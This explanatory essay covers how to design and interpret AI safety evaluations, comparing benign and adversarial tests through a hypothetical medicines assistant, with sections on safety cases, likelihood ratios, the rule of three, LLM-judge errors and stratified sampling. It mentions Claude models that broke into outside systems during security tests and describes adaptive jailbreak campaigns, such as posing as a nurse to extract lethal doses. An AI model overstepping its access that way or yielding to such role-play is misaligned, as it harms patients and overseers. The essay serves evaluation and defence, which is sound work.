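# Choosing between benign and adversarial tests of an AI system's safety claims

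## Safety claims and the two kinds of test

A safety evaluation tests how readily an AI system causes harm or helps someone else cause it. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a system, and outside evaluators run them to check the developers' claims. An evaluator can ask the system ordinary questions and count the bad answers, or try to make it fail. Ordinary questions cost so little that an evaluator can ask thousands, but a serious attempt to break the system costs far more, and most budgets cover only a few. The right split between the two kinds of test depends mostly on exactly what the developer has claimed.

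A hypothetical assistant answers the public's questions about medicines, including their doses and side effects. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. The assistant's developer claims that it does not give dangerous dosing advice. The problem is a standard one. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from the large AI developer Anthropic, uses a question about a drug dose as its example of a high-risk request from a user who means no harm.

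### The claim and the argument around it

A safety claim is a statement about how rarely, or under what pressure, a system causes a stated harm. The developer's sentence about dosing advice is not quite specific enough to qualify. Four grams of paracetamol a day is the usual ceiling for a healthy adult but dangerous for a toddler, so the meaning of "dangerous" depends on the patient. The sentence also leaves open whether one bad answer in a million would make it false, and whether an answer counts if the user spent an afternoon tricking the assistant into giving it. If an evaluator starts testing before settling these points, nobody will be able to match the results to a claim.

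Engineers in older safety-critical industries gather their claims into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a definition that ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also ties its definition to a particular training or deployment context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope in which the case holds. For the medicines assistant, the scope might be adults who ask in English through the company's own app. A test on English questions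 that finds no failures would then not support a safety claim for a pharmacy chain that wants to offer the assistant in Portuguese.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish the claim, which is a true-or-false statement, from the evidence, such as test results, and from the argument that connects them. People tend to skip the argument. If the evidence is that "the assistant passed 5,000 test questions", the argument might include the statement that "those questions resemble the ones that patients ask", which can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. The argument can also become outdated because, as Lee and colleagues note, many applications run on another company's model, which may change without the application's owner having any say in it.

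Full safety cases for AI are not yet common practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as something the company is building towards. But published claims are getting more specific. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, using graded terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Outside evaluators have begun to organise their work around such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators who work inside AI companies should try to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims.

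### Test cases, failures and harm rates

A test case is an input to the system together with a rule for judging the output. The input might be one question or a conversation of twenty messages. The rule might be to count as harmful any answer that recommends more than the official maximum dose for the patient described. A test is a failure if the evaluator observes the stated harm and a pass otherwise. A set of tests with no failures is a clean result.

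In a test of dosing advice, the evaluator treats a bad answer as a stand-in for an injured patient, though a real patient might have read the packet first and avoided the harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) and warn against relying too heavily on stand-ins, because halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. A pass/fail count gives a slightly high dose of vitamin C the same weight as a tenfold overdose of morphine. Evaluators can avoid this by including severity in the stated harm before testing starts.

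The harm rate is the probability that one use, drawn from a stated population of uses, results in the harm. The population that usually matters is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in real use, which software engineers call the operational profile. To show how much the mix matters, Yu and colleagues multiplied a model's failure rate on each category of request by how common that category is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests about self-harm made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries, and hateful or toxic ones about 14 in 10,000. Per 100,000 queries, that gives roughly 1 unrefused request about self-harm and 7 involving hate or toxicity, about a sixfold difference, compared with a twofold difference on the benchmark.

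A harm rate therefore depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four other factors: how the tester draws out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling. Changing any of these changes the harm rate, even if the model stays the same. For example, the rate goes up if the evaluator of the medicines assistant decides halfway through that a missing warning about liver disease also counts as a failure.

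### What "benign" and "adversarial" mean

A benign test is a test case that resembles ordinary use and isn't built to make the system fail. An adversarial test is one that somebody chose or built to make the system fail. Software engineers have long faced a version of this choice, between operational and debug testing. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, recommends selecting standard test data that mirrors what the product will encounter, and adversarial data that is likely to elicit bad answers.

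A prompt's wording is a poor guide to whether a test is benign or adversarial. Google counts some innocuous-looking queries as "implicitly adversarial" because they touch on sensitive subjects such as health. "How much ibuprofen can I give my daughter?" is a benign test if the evaluator drew it at random from users' questions, but an adversarial one if the evaluator picked it because the assistant tends not to ask how much the child weighs.

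Some evaluators also call a request benign when it merely lacks a disguise, as when a user asks outright how much of a sedative would kill someone. This usage is misleading because such a request tests whether the assistant refuses when refusing is easy. The result has almost no bearing on the case of the parent with the ibuprofen, where the danger is a wrong number in a helpful answer. If undisguised harmful requests appear in a random sample of real traffic, they belong in the benign set in the same proportion. If the evaluator writes five hundred of them to see what gets through, the set is adversarial, though only weakly. Suites such as XSTest also cause confusion. Its 250 safe prompts, as Kaur notes, measure over-refusal, so a bad score on them means that the system turned away people it should have helped, which may well be a fault in a medicines assistant but is different from giving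 dangerous dosing advice.

"Adversarial" also covers two different procedures. A fixed attack set is a list of prompts written in advance and given to every system. In an adaptive campaign, the tester, who may be a person or another AI system, reads each reply and adapts the next attempt to it. For example, if the assistant refuses a question about a lethal dose, the tester might claim to be a nurse, and if that partly works, a nurse with a patient in front of her. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) distinguished fixed automated tests from this kind of dynamic probing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Fixed tests still dominate. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and only 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate.

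The difference affects how an evaluator should count trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. Reporting them as a hundred trials inflates the sample size a hundredfold. A second trial needs a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

### Four forms of claim

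In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis suggests reading an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. For the medicines assistant, the answer depends on which of four claims the developer has in mind.

| Form of claim | Example | Tests that can support it | Tests that can refute it |
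|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is rare in ordinary use | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary dosing questions get a dangerous answer | Benign tests drawn from real use | Benign tests with too many failures; an adversarial failure on an input that proves to be common |
| The harm never happens | No question ever gets a dangerous answer | None can prove it | One genuine failure, benign or adversarial |
| The system resists a stated attacker | A practised trickster with three days and the chat window cannot get a dangerous answer | Repeated adaptive campaigns at that level | A success within the stated limits; a benign failure |
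| The system is safer than its predecessor | Dangerous answers are half as frequent as in last year's version | The same tests on both versions, benign or adversarial | The same tests, if the new version does no better |

Testing a claim that failures are rare requires counting how many occur in a sample of questions. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, exactly at the developer's limit. By Kaur's figures, a set of 520 questions would produce no failures 59% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 questions to bring that chance down to 5%. A single failure among those 3,000 is not enough to reject the claim, since a system at the limit would produce three on average. Twelve failures would be enough, because a system at the limit would produce that many or more in fewer than one in ten thousand runs of the test.

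Passing an attack set supports this claim much less than one might expect, even though attacks look harder than ordinary questions. Kaur shows that a clean result limits the harm rate only on the distribution that the tests came from. Without some further assumption, it puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment, because the harm may occur in cases that the tests hardly cover. For example, an assistant might withstand every attack in the set but confuse teaspoons with tablespoons. If none of the attacks involve spoon measures, they would miss this error, which could affect many parents' questions. To apply the result to deployment, the evaluator has to argue that any failure in ordinary use would also have occurred under attack, which is false for the spoon error.

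An adversarial failure shows that the harm can happen, but not how often. An evaluator who follows it up can still disprove a claim that the harm is rare. Suppose a tester notices the trouble with spoons, and further tests show that half of all questions about children's doses in teaspoons get a dangerous answer. According to the developer's logs, such questions make up 1% of traffic. These questions alone give a harm rate of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is five times the claimed ceiling. Weidinger and colleagues describe the same sequence in general terms, in which open-ended probing raises a question and a directed test then measures the answer.

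A claim that a system never fails is different, because a single genuine failure refutes it. A failure is genuine if the input falls within the claim's scope, the result can be reproduced, and the grader has not made an error such as mistaking micrograms for milligrams. No number of passed tests can prove the claim. A system that gives one dangerous answer per 100,000 questions will pass all of 10,000 random tests about 90% of the time. If it then answers a million questions a month, it will give about ten dangerous answers a month. Running a million tests would not prove the claim either, because a system that gives one dangerous answer per ten million questions would also pass them all about 90% of the time.

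The same asymmetry applies to claims of inability, such as Lee and colleagues' example that a model "cannot perform X harmful capability". A reproduced failure almost disproves such a claim, as Kaur points out, while a clean result from rare-event testing barely changes how likely the claim is to be true. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is for an unsafe system and for an acceptable one, measures this difference. A developer who means "never" needs a different kind of evidence, such as a design in which the assistant can only copy doses from a table that pharmacists have checked. Even then, someone has to show that it copies from the right row. Most developers would do better to state a failure rate instead of claiming "never".

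A claim about resistance must specify the attacker's skill, time and access. Passing benign tests doesn't support the claim, but failing one counts against it because an attacker can ask ordinary questions too. Failing a test from a fixed attack set refutes the claim if the stated attacker could have found or written that prompt. Passing is weaker evidence, since the model may have learned to refuse little beyond those particular phrasings. The main support has to come from adaptive testing, which takes many campaigns. If the developer claims that fewer than one in ten such attackers would succeed, the evaluator needs 29 independent campaigns with no successful attack. A system that exactly one in ten attackers could break would then have less than a 5% chance of surviving them all (0.9 to the power 29 is 0.047). A single success would not refute this weaker claim. If a team breaks the assistant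 using a month of work and a copy of the model's internals, a claim about three days at a chat window still stands, although a buyer would want to know about the break.

"Safer than its predecessor" is probably the safety claim that developers make most casually. Anthropic acknowledges that it means the new model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. A new version of the medicines assistant might resist last year's tricks but do worse on questions involving spoons, and the choice of tests would then decide which version looks safer. Comparing versions also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By contrast, 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to keep the chance of clearing a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%. The baseline may also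 be poor, so a system half as dangerous as its predecessor may still be too dangerous. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that a system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody ever formally certified the baseline.

### What the tests cost

Benign tests are usually cheap because machines can do nearly all of the work. A language model can turn a few hundred real questions into several thousand similar ones, the assistant answers them, and another program compares each dose with a reference table. Automatic review can now cover millions of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

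Fixed attack sets share much of this advantage. In the workflow in Google's guide, people write a few dozen seed queries per category, software multiplies them and labels the outputs, and human raters check the classifier's low-confidence labels. The effort therefore rises sharply only when testers adapt their attacks to the system. An adaptive campaign needs hours or days of attention from someone who knows how such systems break. The results are also harder to judge. An answer about a patient with failing kidneys, given after forty messages of role-play, will not match any row in a table, so a pharmacist has to read it. When the developer updates the model, the old questions can run again overnight, but the campaign has to start over.

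Published figures on adversarial testing tend to describe effort rather than price. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* puts the number of participants in the hundreds. The company compared its bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers, run between 20 April and 11 September 2026, with its own automated attack system. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated system beat the human participants in 23 of 24 tests, within 48 hours. Adaptive attacks may therefore be getting much cheaper, at least for a developer that attacks its own safeguards. The 48 hours do not include the work of building the system, and an outside evaluator with a small budget may have no such tool.

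Made-up but plausible prices illustrate the cost gap for the medicines assistant. Generating, answering and grading one benign question costs 5 cents. A pharmacist also checks one answer in fifty at $5 each, which adds an average of 10 cents per question. An adversarial campaign takes a skilled tester three days at $800 a day, plus $200 for a pharmacist to judge the results, so it costs $2,600, about as much as 17,000 benign questions. The 3,000 questions for the claim about ordinary use cost $450 in total, and the 29 campaigns for the claim about attackers cost $75,400.

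## Working out what a pass or a failure says about the claim

Suppose the evaluator asks the medicines assistant 520 dosing questions and sees no dangerous answers. How reassuring this result is depends on how likely an unsafe assistant would be to produce it too. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio below 1 favours the view that the system is acceptable, a ratio above 1 favours the view that it is unsafe, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

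### Odds, ratios and bits

The likelihood ratio acts on odds. An evaluator who sees a 20% chance that the assistant is unsafe and an 80% chance that it is acceptable holds odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, that it is unsafe. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives, is then a single multiplication:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If a result is half as probable for an unsafe system as for an acceptable one, the ratio is 0.5, and the odds that the system is unsafe fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The probability that it is unsafe is the odds divided by one plus the odds, here 0.125 / 1.125, or 11%.

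Ratios from independent tests multiply, so their logarithms add, which is easier to keep track of over thousands of tests. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The statistician I. J. Good surveyed work on this kind of measure in *Weight of Evidence* and thought the topic almost as important as probability itself.

To calculate a ratio, the evaluator has to put numbers on "unsafe" and "acceptable". Suppose an unsafe assistant gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000, which is the developer's limit, and an acceptable one to 1 in 2,000. Call these harm rates p1 and p0. An unsafe assistant passes one question with probability 1 − p1, and passes n independent questions in a row with probability (1 − p1)^n. The same holds for the acceptable assistant with p0, so the ratio for a clean result is

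[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

Kaur works this out for 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of attack prompts. The acceptable system gets a clean result 77% of the time, compared with the 59% already given for the unsafe one, so the ratio is 0.77, which is equivalent to 0.375 bits of evidence. After a clean result, an evaluator who started at even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe at 44%.

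If one of the 520 answers is dangerous, the ratio is p1/p0 for the failure multiplied by the ratio for the 519 passes, or 2 × 0.77 = 1.54. This raises the evaluator's probability only from 50% to 61%, so one failure, like a pass on all 520, is weak evidence about the claim.

The same 520 passes are stronger evidence of safety when the harm is more common. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which experts rated 11 of 1,000 AI outputs unsafe and inappropriate. The 1,000 outputs all came from cases where the AI had raised an alert, so they are not a random sample, but they suggest that rates near 1 in 100 occur in medicine. With p1 at 1 in 100 and p0 at 1 in 200, an unsafe system passes all 520 tests only 0.5% of the time, against 7.4% for an acceptable one. The ratio is 0.073, or about 3.8 bits, which lowers even odds to a 7% chance that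 the system is unsafe. The passes carry ten times as many bits here because a system that fails this often would probably have failed at least one test by now.

Using two fixed failure rates is a simplification, because nobody knows how unsafe an unsafe assistant would be. An evaluator who thinks it is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 questions or once in 100 can average the two chances of a clean result, 59.4% and 0.5%, to get 30%. Dividing by the acceptable system's 77% gives a ratio of 0.39. The ratio is this low mostly because a clean result nearly rules out the worse assistant. The evaluator has learned little about the one that fails once in 1,000 questions, so quoting 0.39 for both would be misleading.

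### Whether a clean result can outweigh a failure

Kaur argues that above a certain harm rate, which the paper calls the crossing rate, a clean result carries more bits of evidence than a result with one failure. If r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate (p0/p1), the crossing rate for n tests is approximately ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]. For 520 tests and an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, this is 0.00133, or about 1 in 750. The crossing rate falls as the test set grows, to about 7 in a million for 100,000 tests.

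The arithmetic is correct but easy to misread, because a set with one failure also contains 519 passes. When p1 is twice p0, the failure contributes one bit of evidence towards "unsafe" and the passes contribute some evidence towards "acceptable". At the crossing rate, the passes contribute half a bit, so the set points towards "unsafe" by half a bit. A set with no failures points towards "acceptable" by the same amount. At twice the crossing rate, about 1 in 375, the passes cancel the failure. At higher rates, a set with one failure is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unsafe system would have failed more often.

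| Failures in 520 tests | Ratio if unsafe is 1 in 1,000 and acceptable 1 in 2,000 | Ratio if unsafe is 1 in 100 and acceptable 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 6.18 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 49.5 | 4.80 |

With an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, the evaluator would expect about five failures from an unsafe system and between two and three from an acceptable one. It takes at least four failures to raise the odds that the system is unsafe. A single failure lowers those odds, and a clean result lowers them more. Kaur's main example of a clean result beating a failure, by a factor of 1.4, comes from this column. Kaur acknowledges that the direction of the evidence changes, but writes in the abstract only of a clean result "outweighing" a failure. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean one stronger, only when the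 unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. At 1 in 500, for instance, a clean result has a ratio of 0.59 and one failure a ratio of 1.19.

Even when a single failure suggests that the failure rate is low, the evaluator has to examine that failure, because it may be the first sign of a wider fault like the one with teaspoons.

The calculation is different for a claim that the assistant *cannot* give a dangerous answer. For that claim, the ratio for a reproduced failure is 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a failure that never happened. If grading mistakes survive a repeat test 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. Kaur warns against comparing that 100 with the 0.77 given above for a clean result, because the two ratios measure different things.

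### How much evidence is enough

A ratio of 0.77 is too weak to justify releasing a medicines assistant. Whether 0.1 is strong enough depends on how likely the system was to be unsafe before the test, and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay an acceptable one.

Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice when the chance that the system is unsafe, times the cost of releasing it, is no greater than the chance that it is acceptable, times the cost of delay. Rearranged, this means that the odds of "unsafe" after testing must be no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio, so the test result has to satisfy

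likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × starting odds)

Suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. If the starting odds are even, a pass justifies release only if the ratio of an unsafe system's chance of passing to a safe system's chance is 0.01 or lower, which is at least 6.6 bits of evidence for safety. An evaluator who starts with a 10% chance of "unsafe" has odds of 1 to 9 and can accept a ratio of up to 0.09. One who has seen earlier versions fail and starts at 80% needs a ratio of 0.0025 or lower.

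People will disagree about both inputs. A delay mostly hurts the developer and a bad release mostly hurts patients, so the developer may well propose an L of 5 where a regulator would choose 100. It helps to fix L before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which value would allow the assistant to be released. It also helps to publish the likelihood ratio separately from the verdict, so that a hospital with different starting odds can multiply the ratio by those odds.

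The threshold converts directly into a number of tests. Each pass multiplies the odds by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), so the number of passes needed to reach a required ratio τ is

n = ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

or roughly ln(1/τ) / (p1 − p0) when both rates are small. Kaur's figures for a clean result take the acceptable rate to be half the unsafe one. The costs use the 15 cents per benign question assumed earlier.

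| Unsafe harm rate | Clean tests for a tenfold fall in the odds | Cost | Clean tests for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | $69 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | $690 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | $6,907 | 92,097 |

A harm that is ten times rarer takes a test set ten times larger to produce equally strong evidence. Any test budget therefore limits how far one result can shift the odds, a limit Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. A system that passes every test the budget allows reaches the ceiling for evidence of safety, and rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it. With at most 100,000 tests, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends finding another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Adversarial campaigns can help if unsafe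 systems fail them much more often than acceptable ones do.

These sample sizes show how much a clean result is worth, but not how likely one is. An acceptable assistant that fails once in 2,000 questions has only a 10% chance of passing all 4,602, and a 1% chance of passing all 9,204. An evaluator who insists on a clean result will reject nearly every assistant of that quality.

A better plan allows for some failures and counts them. Each failure doubles the odds that the assistant is unsafe, and it takes 1,386 passes to cancel that. Over 15,000 questions, the acceptable assistant would fail 7.5 times on average. The failures would add 7.5 bits towards "unsafe" and the passes would subtract 10.8, leaving 3.3 bits in the assistant's favour, or a tenfold fall in the odds. A realistic budget for that shift is therefore about $2,250, not $690. The problem is smaller if acceptable assistants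 fail much less often than the limit allows. If "acceptable" means 1 failure in 10,000 questions, 2,558 passes without a failure are enough for the tenfold shift, and an acceptable assistant has a 77% chance of achieving this.

### The zero-failure bound

Evaluators can also report a clean result without choosing an acceptable harm rate, by giving an upper 95% confidence bound on the system's harm rate. A system with harm rate p passes all 520 tests with probability (1 − p)^520, which falls to 5% when p is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. That rate is the upper bound because any system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

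The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here it gives 3/520, or 0.58%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" for more than 30 cases, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff also use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

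If the medicines assistant gives no dangerous answers in 520 tests, the upper bound on its harm rate is still nearly six times the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. Passing all 3,000 of the questions budgeted earlier would lower the bound to that limit.

95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the harm rate is below the bound. A system with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 3,000 tests 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 passes them 22% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.22, so a pass cuts the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of 4.5, not 20.

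The bound is also a poor estimate of the harm rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, but nobody would conclude from these results that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a distribution of plausible risks centred on the old agent's, and the absence of reactions lowers the expected risk to 0.022%.

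The same method works for the assistant if the evaluator has relevant experience to start from. Suppose experience with similar assistants suggests a starting belief equivalent to seeing about 1 failure in 1,000 questions. Adding 520 passes lowers the estimated failure rate to 1 in 1,520, or 0.066%. But about two-thirds of those 1,520 questions were never asked, and a developer can choose a starting belief that favors its own system. Winkler and colleagues show that priors meant to be neutral don't solve this, because when the data contain no failures, the estimate changes a lot from one "neutral" prior to another.

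Using the bound as an estimate can even make a system look safer than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the chance that she had the disorder, her father needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives a cautiously high rate, which implied a 1.8% chance that she was ill. The best estimate of the rate implied 5.3%, almost three times as much, because the lower the false-positive rate, the more likely it is that a baby who tests positive is ill.

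Safety evaluators can make the same mistake when they compare versions. Suppose last year's assistant passed all 520 of its tests and the evaluator, to be careful, records its harm rate as 0.57%. A new version that fails 2 questions in 1,000 then looks nearly three times as safe as the old one, even though the old one failed none of its tests.

### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

All of these calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the 520 questions are 52 questions in ten wordings each, they provide less evidence than 520 independent questions would. The calculations also assume that the questions come from the population the claim covers and that the grader is always right. The last assumption is often false when the grader is an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's output.

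Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted known errors, such as tenfold doses, in records of AI agents working with patients' files. Six LLM judges reviewed both the faulty records and the correct originals. Given the full records, they caught 71% to 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct records. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best, caught 85% and wrongly flagged 3%.

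Suppose the evaluator uses a judge this good on the 520 dosing questions. The proportion of answers that it flags will be

(harm rate × 0.85) + [(1 − harm rate) × 0.03]

If the assistant fails once in 1,000 questions, the judge should flag about 3.08% of answers, or 16.0 out of 520. If it fails once in 2,000, the judge should flag about 3.04%, or 15.8. If the judge flags 16 answers, the likelihood ratio between these two failure rates is 1.00 to two decimal places. Because of the false alarms, the result gives almost no evidence for either rate, even though most people would call this a good judge.

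*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard correction from medical screening. For harms, it subtracts the judge's false-alarm rate from the observed rate and divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With an estimated false-alarm rate of 3% and a detection rate of 85%, 16 flags in 520 give (0.0308 − 0.03) / 0.82, or about 0.09%. But if the true false-alarm rate is 2.5%, the same 16 flags mean a harm rate of 0.7%, and if it is 3.5%, the corrected rate is below zero. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, but at such low harm rates they will be too wide to use unless people have graded a very large calibration set.

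Having a pharmacist read the flagged answers works better. At $5 each, 16 answers cost $80, about as much as the 520 questions themselves. This removes the false alarms if the pharmacist is right. The judge still misses 15% of dangerous answers, so the evaluator sees harm rates 15% lower than the true ones. That loss is tolerable, since a clean result after the pharmacist's check has a ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.77, and a tenfold shift takes 5,415 tests instead of 4,602. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found a similar proportion of misses with chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide, where the judges caught between 77% and 85% of clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm.

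The adjustment only works if the judge misses failures more or less at random. Ghafouri found that MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. If a judge cannot recognise a teaspoon error, the assistant will pass every question that contains one, and asking more questions won't help. Different kinds of grader can catch errors that others miss. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%.

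The evaluator also can't assume that judges err on the side of caution. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, found that one judge called 44% of a set of clinical answers unsafe, when a majority of clinicians would have called only 6.7% unsafe. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), by contrast, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. The evaluator therefore has to measure a judge's errors on the kind of answers it will grade. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a mismatch between the calibration answers and the test answers can bias the corrected figure without showing up in the usual checks.

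That mismatch is likely when an evaluator calibrates a judge on ordinary answers and then uses it on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. These answers were harder to judge than usual because the researchers kept only those that another automated judge had already flagged, but an evaluator checking an apparently successful attack faces the same kind of answer. Cutting the $200 for a pharmacist from each adversarial campaign would therefore be a poor way to save money.

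## Selecting benign tests that represent real use

The ideal test of the claim about ordinary dosing questions would use a random sample of the questions patients will ask next year. Nobody has those questions yet, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as an ordinary question and find a good substitute for that sample.

### Defining the population

The evaluator first needs to decide whether to sample conversations or questions. If 90% of conversations with the assistant contain one question and the other 10% contain eleven, the long conversations supply 55% of all questions. An evaluator who samples conversations at random and tests only the first question of each will miss faults that appear later, such as forgetting the patient's age. The developer's claim is about questions, so the evaluator should sample questions and include the messages that came before each one.

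Gaps in the logs also narrow the population that a test represents. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI but left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files, among others. They note that their rates best describe the traffic that remained. If patients can send the medicines assistant photographs of packets but the usable logs contain only text, the developer has to drop photographs from the claim or test them separately.

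The period the logs cover matters because parents ask about fevers in winter and hay fever in spring. A full year of logs covers every season, but the oldest questions may predate a new medicine or a redesigned app. Williams and colleagues used long periods and later suspected that the most recent traffic would have worked better. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may partly explain this.

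### Drawing and weighting the sample

The evaluator should pick questions at random from the chosen population. Even real questions can make an unrepresentative test if someone selects them for another reason, such as difficulty. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reports results on "challenging requests drawn from production". The results show how the model handles hard cases, but they don't measure how often users encounter failures.

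A random sample of 3,000 questions may contain anywhere from about 20 to 40 questions of a kind that makes up 1% of traffic. To control these numbers, the evaluator can divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. If each stratum gets its natural share of the sample, the overall failure rate needs no correction. If the evaluator tests more of some strata than their share, each stratum's failure rate has to be multiplied by its share of real traffic before the rates are added up:

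harm rate = sum over strata of (share of traffic × failures / questions tested)

The figures below are invented.

| Kind of question | Share of traffic | Questions tested | Dangerous answers | Contribution to harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one medicine | 80% | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult, several medicines or organ disease | 15% | 600 | 1 | 0.025% |
| Child, dose in tablets or millilitres | 4% | 450 | 1 | 0.009% |
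| Child, dose in spoons | 1% | 450 | 9 | 0.020% |

The weighted rate is 0.054%, or about 1 in 1,900, which is within the developer's claimed limit, although the raw count of 11 failures in 3,000, or 1 in 273, seems to refute the claim. But one failure among the 1,500 simple adult questions would have doubled the weighted rate. By the rule of three, the harm rate in that stratum could be as high as 0.2% even though all 1,500 passed, and this alone could contribute 0.16% to the total. The evaluator therefore can't yet confirm the claim, and needs to test more simple adult questions to do so. Deliberately testing more of the risky strata is also useful, but for reasons that concern how to divide the budget.

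The shares of traffic need checking as carefully as the failures. If spoon questions make up 3% of traffic instead of 1%, their contribution to the estimate triples. Simple slips can also matter, as in the stratified estimate by Yu and colleagues, which weighted the failure rate for each category of request by its real-world prevalence. Their formula gives about 9 unrefused requests for sexual content per 1,000 queries and 1.5 involving violence or extremism, but their table lists 1.2 and 11.5, which reverses the order of the two risks.

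### Replaying real conversations

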